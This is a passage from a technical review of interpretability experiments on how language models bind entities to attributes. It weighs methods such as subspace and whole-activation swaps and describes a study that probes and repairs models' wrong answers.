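### Which binding results are most exposed

The objections about misleading subspaces apply most strongly when the subspace is trained to make swaps succeed. The multiple-choice benchmark that found an order index with DAS used this method, as did the preliminary work on Qwen3-14B, which trained a three-dimensional subspace. Both used the residual stream, where dormant directions are less likely, but the trained subspace could still combine unrelated directions.

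Feng and colleagues also found direct evidence that DAS can fit a binding task too narrowly, since the subspace they trained on two people did not carry over to a third. Their second-derivative method also uses the model's responses to choose directions, but it worked with a third person, which is important evidence that it found something general.

Dai and colleagues chose their directions without using the model's answers, then tested how edits along those directions changed the answers. The effect is therefore less likely to be a product of how they chose the directions, although they did tune the strength of some edits.

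Gur-Arieh and colleagues swap whole activations in their main experiments, as do Feng and Steinhardt when they swap single entities and attributes. These swaps need no search for a subspace, so they avoid the risk of finding one that combines a direction the model ignores with a dormant one. But each swap copies everything at that token.

Feng and Steinhardt, Zhou, and Li and Webb edit activations using fixed averages, which also leave little to tune. But the edited activation may be unlike any that the model normally produces. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) repeated Feng and Steinhardt's edits and found that the edits moved activations away from their natural distribution, even though the model gave the predicted answers.

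Subspace swaps can also produce activations outside the natural range. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. If we take the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. Whole-activation swaps avoid this at the swapped token, but they can still create an unusual combination with the other tokens.

Grant and colleagues stress that an unnatural activation does not necessarily invalidate an experiment. It is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but misleading if it activates a pathway that normal inputs leave unused. For Feng and Steinhardt's tags, the best evidence against such a pathway is their double exchange, in which swapping the tags on both the entities and the attributes restored the original answers. An unrelated pathway could explain the effect of one swap, but two such disturbances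 would be unlikely to cancel almost perfectly.

### Wrong answers with the right binding inside

Most of these experiments exclude cases where the model answers incorrectly. Li and colleagues explain that if the model fails at the task, a swap might fail for that reason rather than because the hypothesis is wrong. But excluding these cases means the experiments don't show whether the mechanism also operates when the model makes a mistake.

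*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) examines the mistakes models make. Each prompt pairs each of eight entities with a task word, continues with 64 random tokens, and asks for one entity's task. The pairs change every time, so the model cannot know the answer from training. The researchers tested 16 open models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters, and accuracy ranged from 11% to 98%.

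For each model, a linear probe was trained to read the correct task word from the activation at the last token. One third of the prompts were used to train the probe, another third to choose the layer, and the rest to test it. The results cover only test prompts that the model had answered wrongly. Two models made too few mistakes to measure. In the other 14, the probe identified the right word for about 32% of these prompts on average, compared with 12.5% for a random guess among the eight words in the prompt. The highest figure was 65%, in OPT-1.3B.

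If the probe is always right when the binding is readable and otherwise guesses among the eight words, the binding is readable in about 22% of the mistakes. So the average result is clear evidence that the model retains the answer in some of its mistakes, but it does not show this for most of them.

A probe might do better than chance just by predicting some list positions more often than others. To check this, the researchers kept each list fixed and asked about all eight entities in turn. A probe whose predictions didn't depend on the question would be right one time in eight. The probes exceeded this by 37 percentage points on average, so their predictions do depend on the question. However, this control includes prompts that the model answers correctly. If a model mostly fails on later entities, a probe that predicts later positions more often could still gain some accuracy on the failures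 without reading the binding.

### Detecting and repairing the mistakes

When the probe disagrees with the model, the model may have made a mistake. Ravulapalli and colleagues score each answer by the probe's confidence, making the score positive if the probe agrees with the model and negative if it does not. The sign is needed because the probe can be confident and right when the model is wrong.

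This score separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model's own confidence did, raising the AUROC by 0.079 on average. The probe's confidence without the sign gave no measurable improvement. The signed score did not clearly improve on the entropy of the model's output, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. The average gain over entropy was 0.025 (95% interval −0.025 to 0.078). Since entropy requires no probe, the practical case for this detector is modest.

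The researchers also tried to correct the model's answers. For each task word, they calculated the average activation over prompts with that answer. When the probe and model disagreed, they pushed the last token's activation away from the average for the model's word and towards the average for the probe's word. They chose this direction without using the correct answer. These tests used six entities and 256 tokens of code-like filler.

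| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Mistakes repaired | Repaired by a random direction | Repaired when the target is the correct word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.32 | 0.75 | 67% | 8% | 94% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.49 | 0.76 | 63% | 3% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.36 | 0.47 | 29% | 6% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.25 | 0.29 | 10% | 2% | 18% |

The intervention raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by an average of 17 percentage points. It also made some correct answers wrong, with 64% to 97% staying correct. In a separate replication that used the same layer and strength for every model, the intervention corrected at most 19% of mistakes in the four models outside the Pythia family.

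The repairs show that the probe's reading is often good enough to be useful, but they are weaker evidence that the model normally uses what the probe reads. The push points towards a particular answer word, so it could raise that word's probability whether or not the original signal had any role in retrieval. The last column shows this, since the same kind of push repairs almost every mistake in Pythia-1.4B and OLMo-2-7B when it is given the correct word as a target. It repairs few in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, so activations at that layer seem to have little influence on that model's answer.

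### What tests on correct answers leave out

Excluding a model's mistakes changes little when it answers more than 98% of questions correctly, as in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' tasks. It matters more for weaker models and harder prompts. The experiment then shows only how retrieval works when it succeeds, and its IIA doesn't cover the prompts the model got wrong.

*Legible Failures* suggests that the missing prompts are a mixture, so a single explanation of failure is unlikely to cover them all. In some, the correct binding reaches the last token but does not determine the answer, so the earlier steps of retrieval may have worked as usual. In others, a linear probe does not detect the binding. The model may never have formed it, may have lost it before the last token, or may have stored it in a form that the probe cannot read.

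The mixture also seems to depend on the task. When a later instruction replaced a binding, the probe's accuracy on Pythia-1.4B's mistakes was close to guessing. But in their dialogue test, Guo and colleagues could usually read the current value even when the model answered with an old one. The two studies used different models and prompts, so it is unclear which difference explains the contrasting results.

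Activation swaps could help to show whether a binding error starts in the order index or comes later. Suppose a model answers a question about the fourth group with the sixth group's attribute. An experimenter could copy the last token's activation, from a layer before retrieval, into a prompt with different words. If the model then retrieves the fourth group's attribute from the new prompt, the order index was right and the mistake came later. If it retrieves the sixth group's attribute, the index was already wrong.
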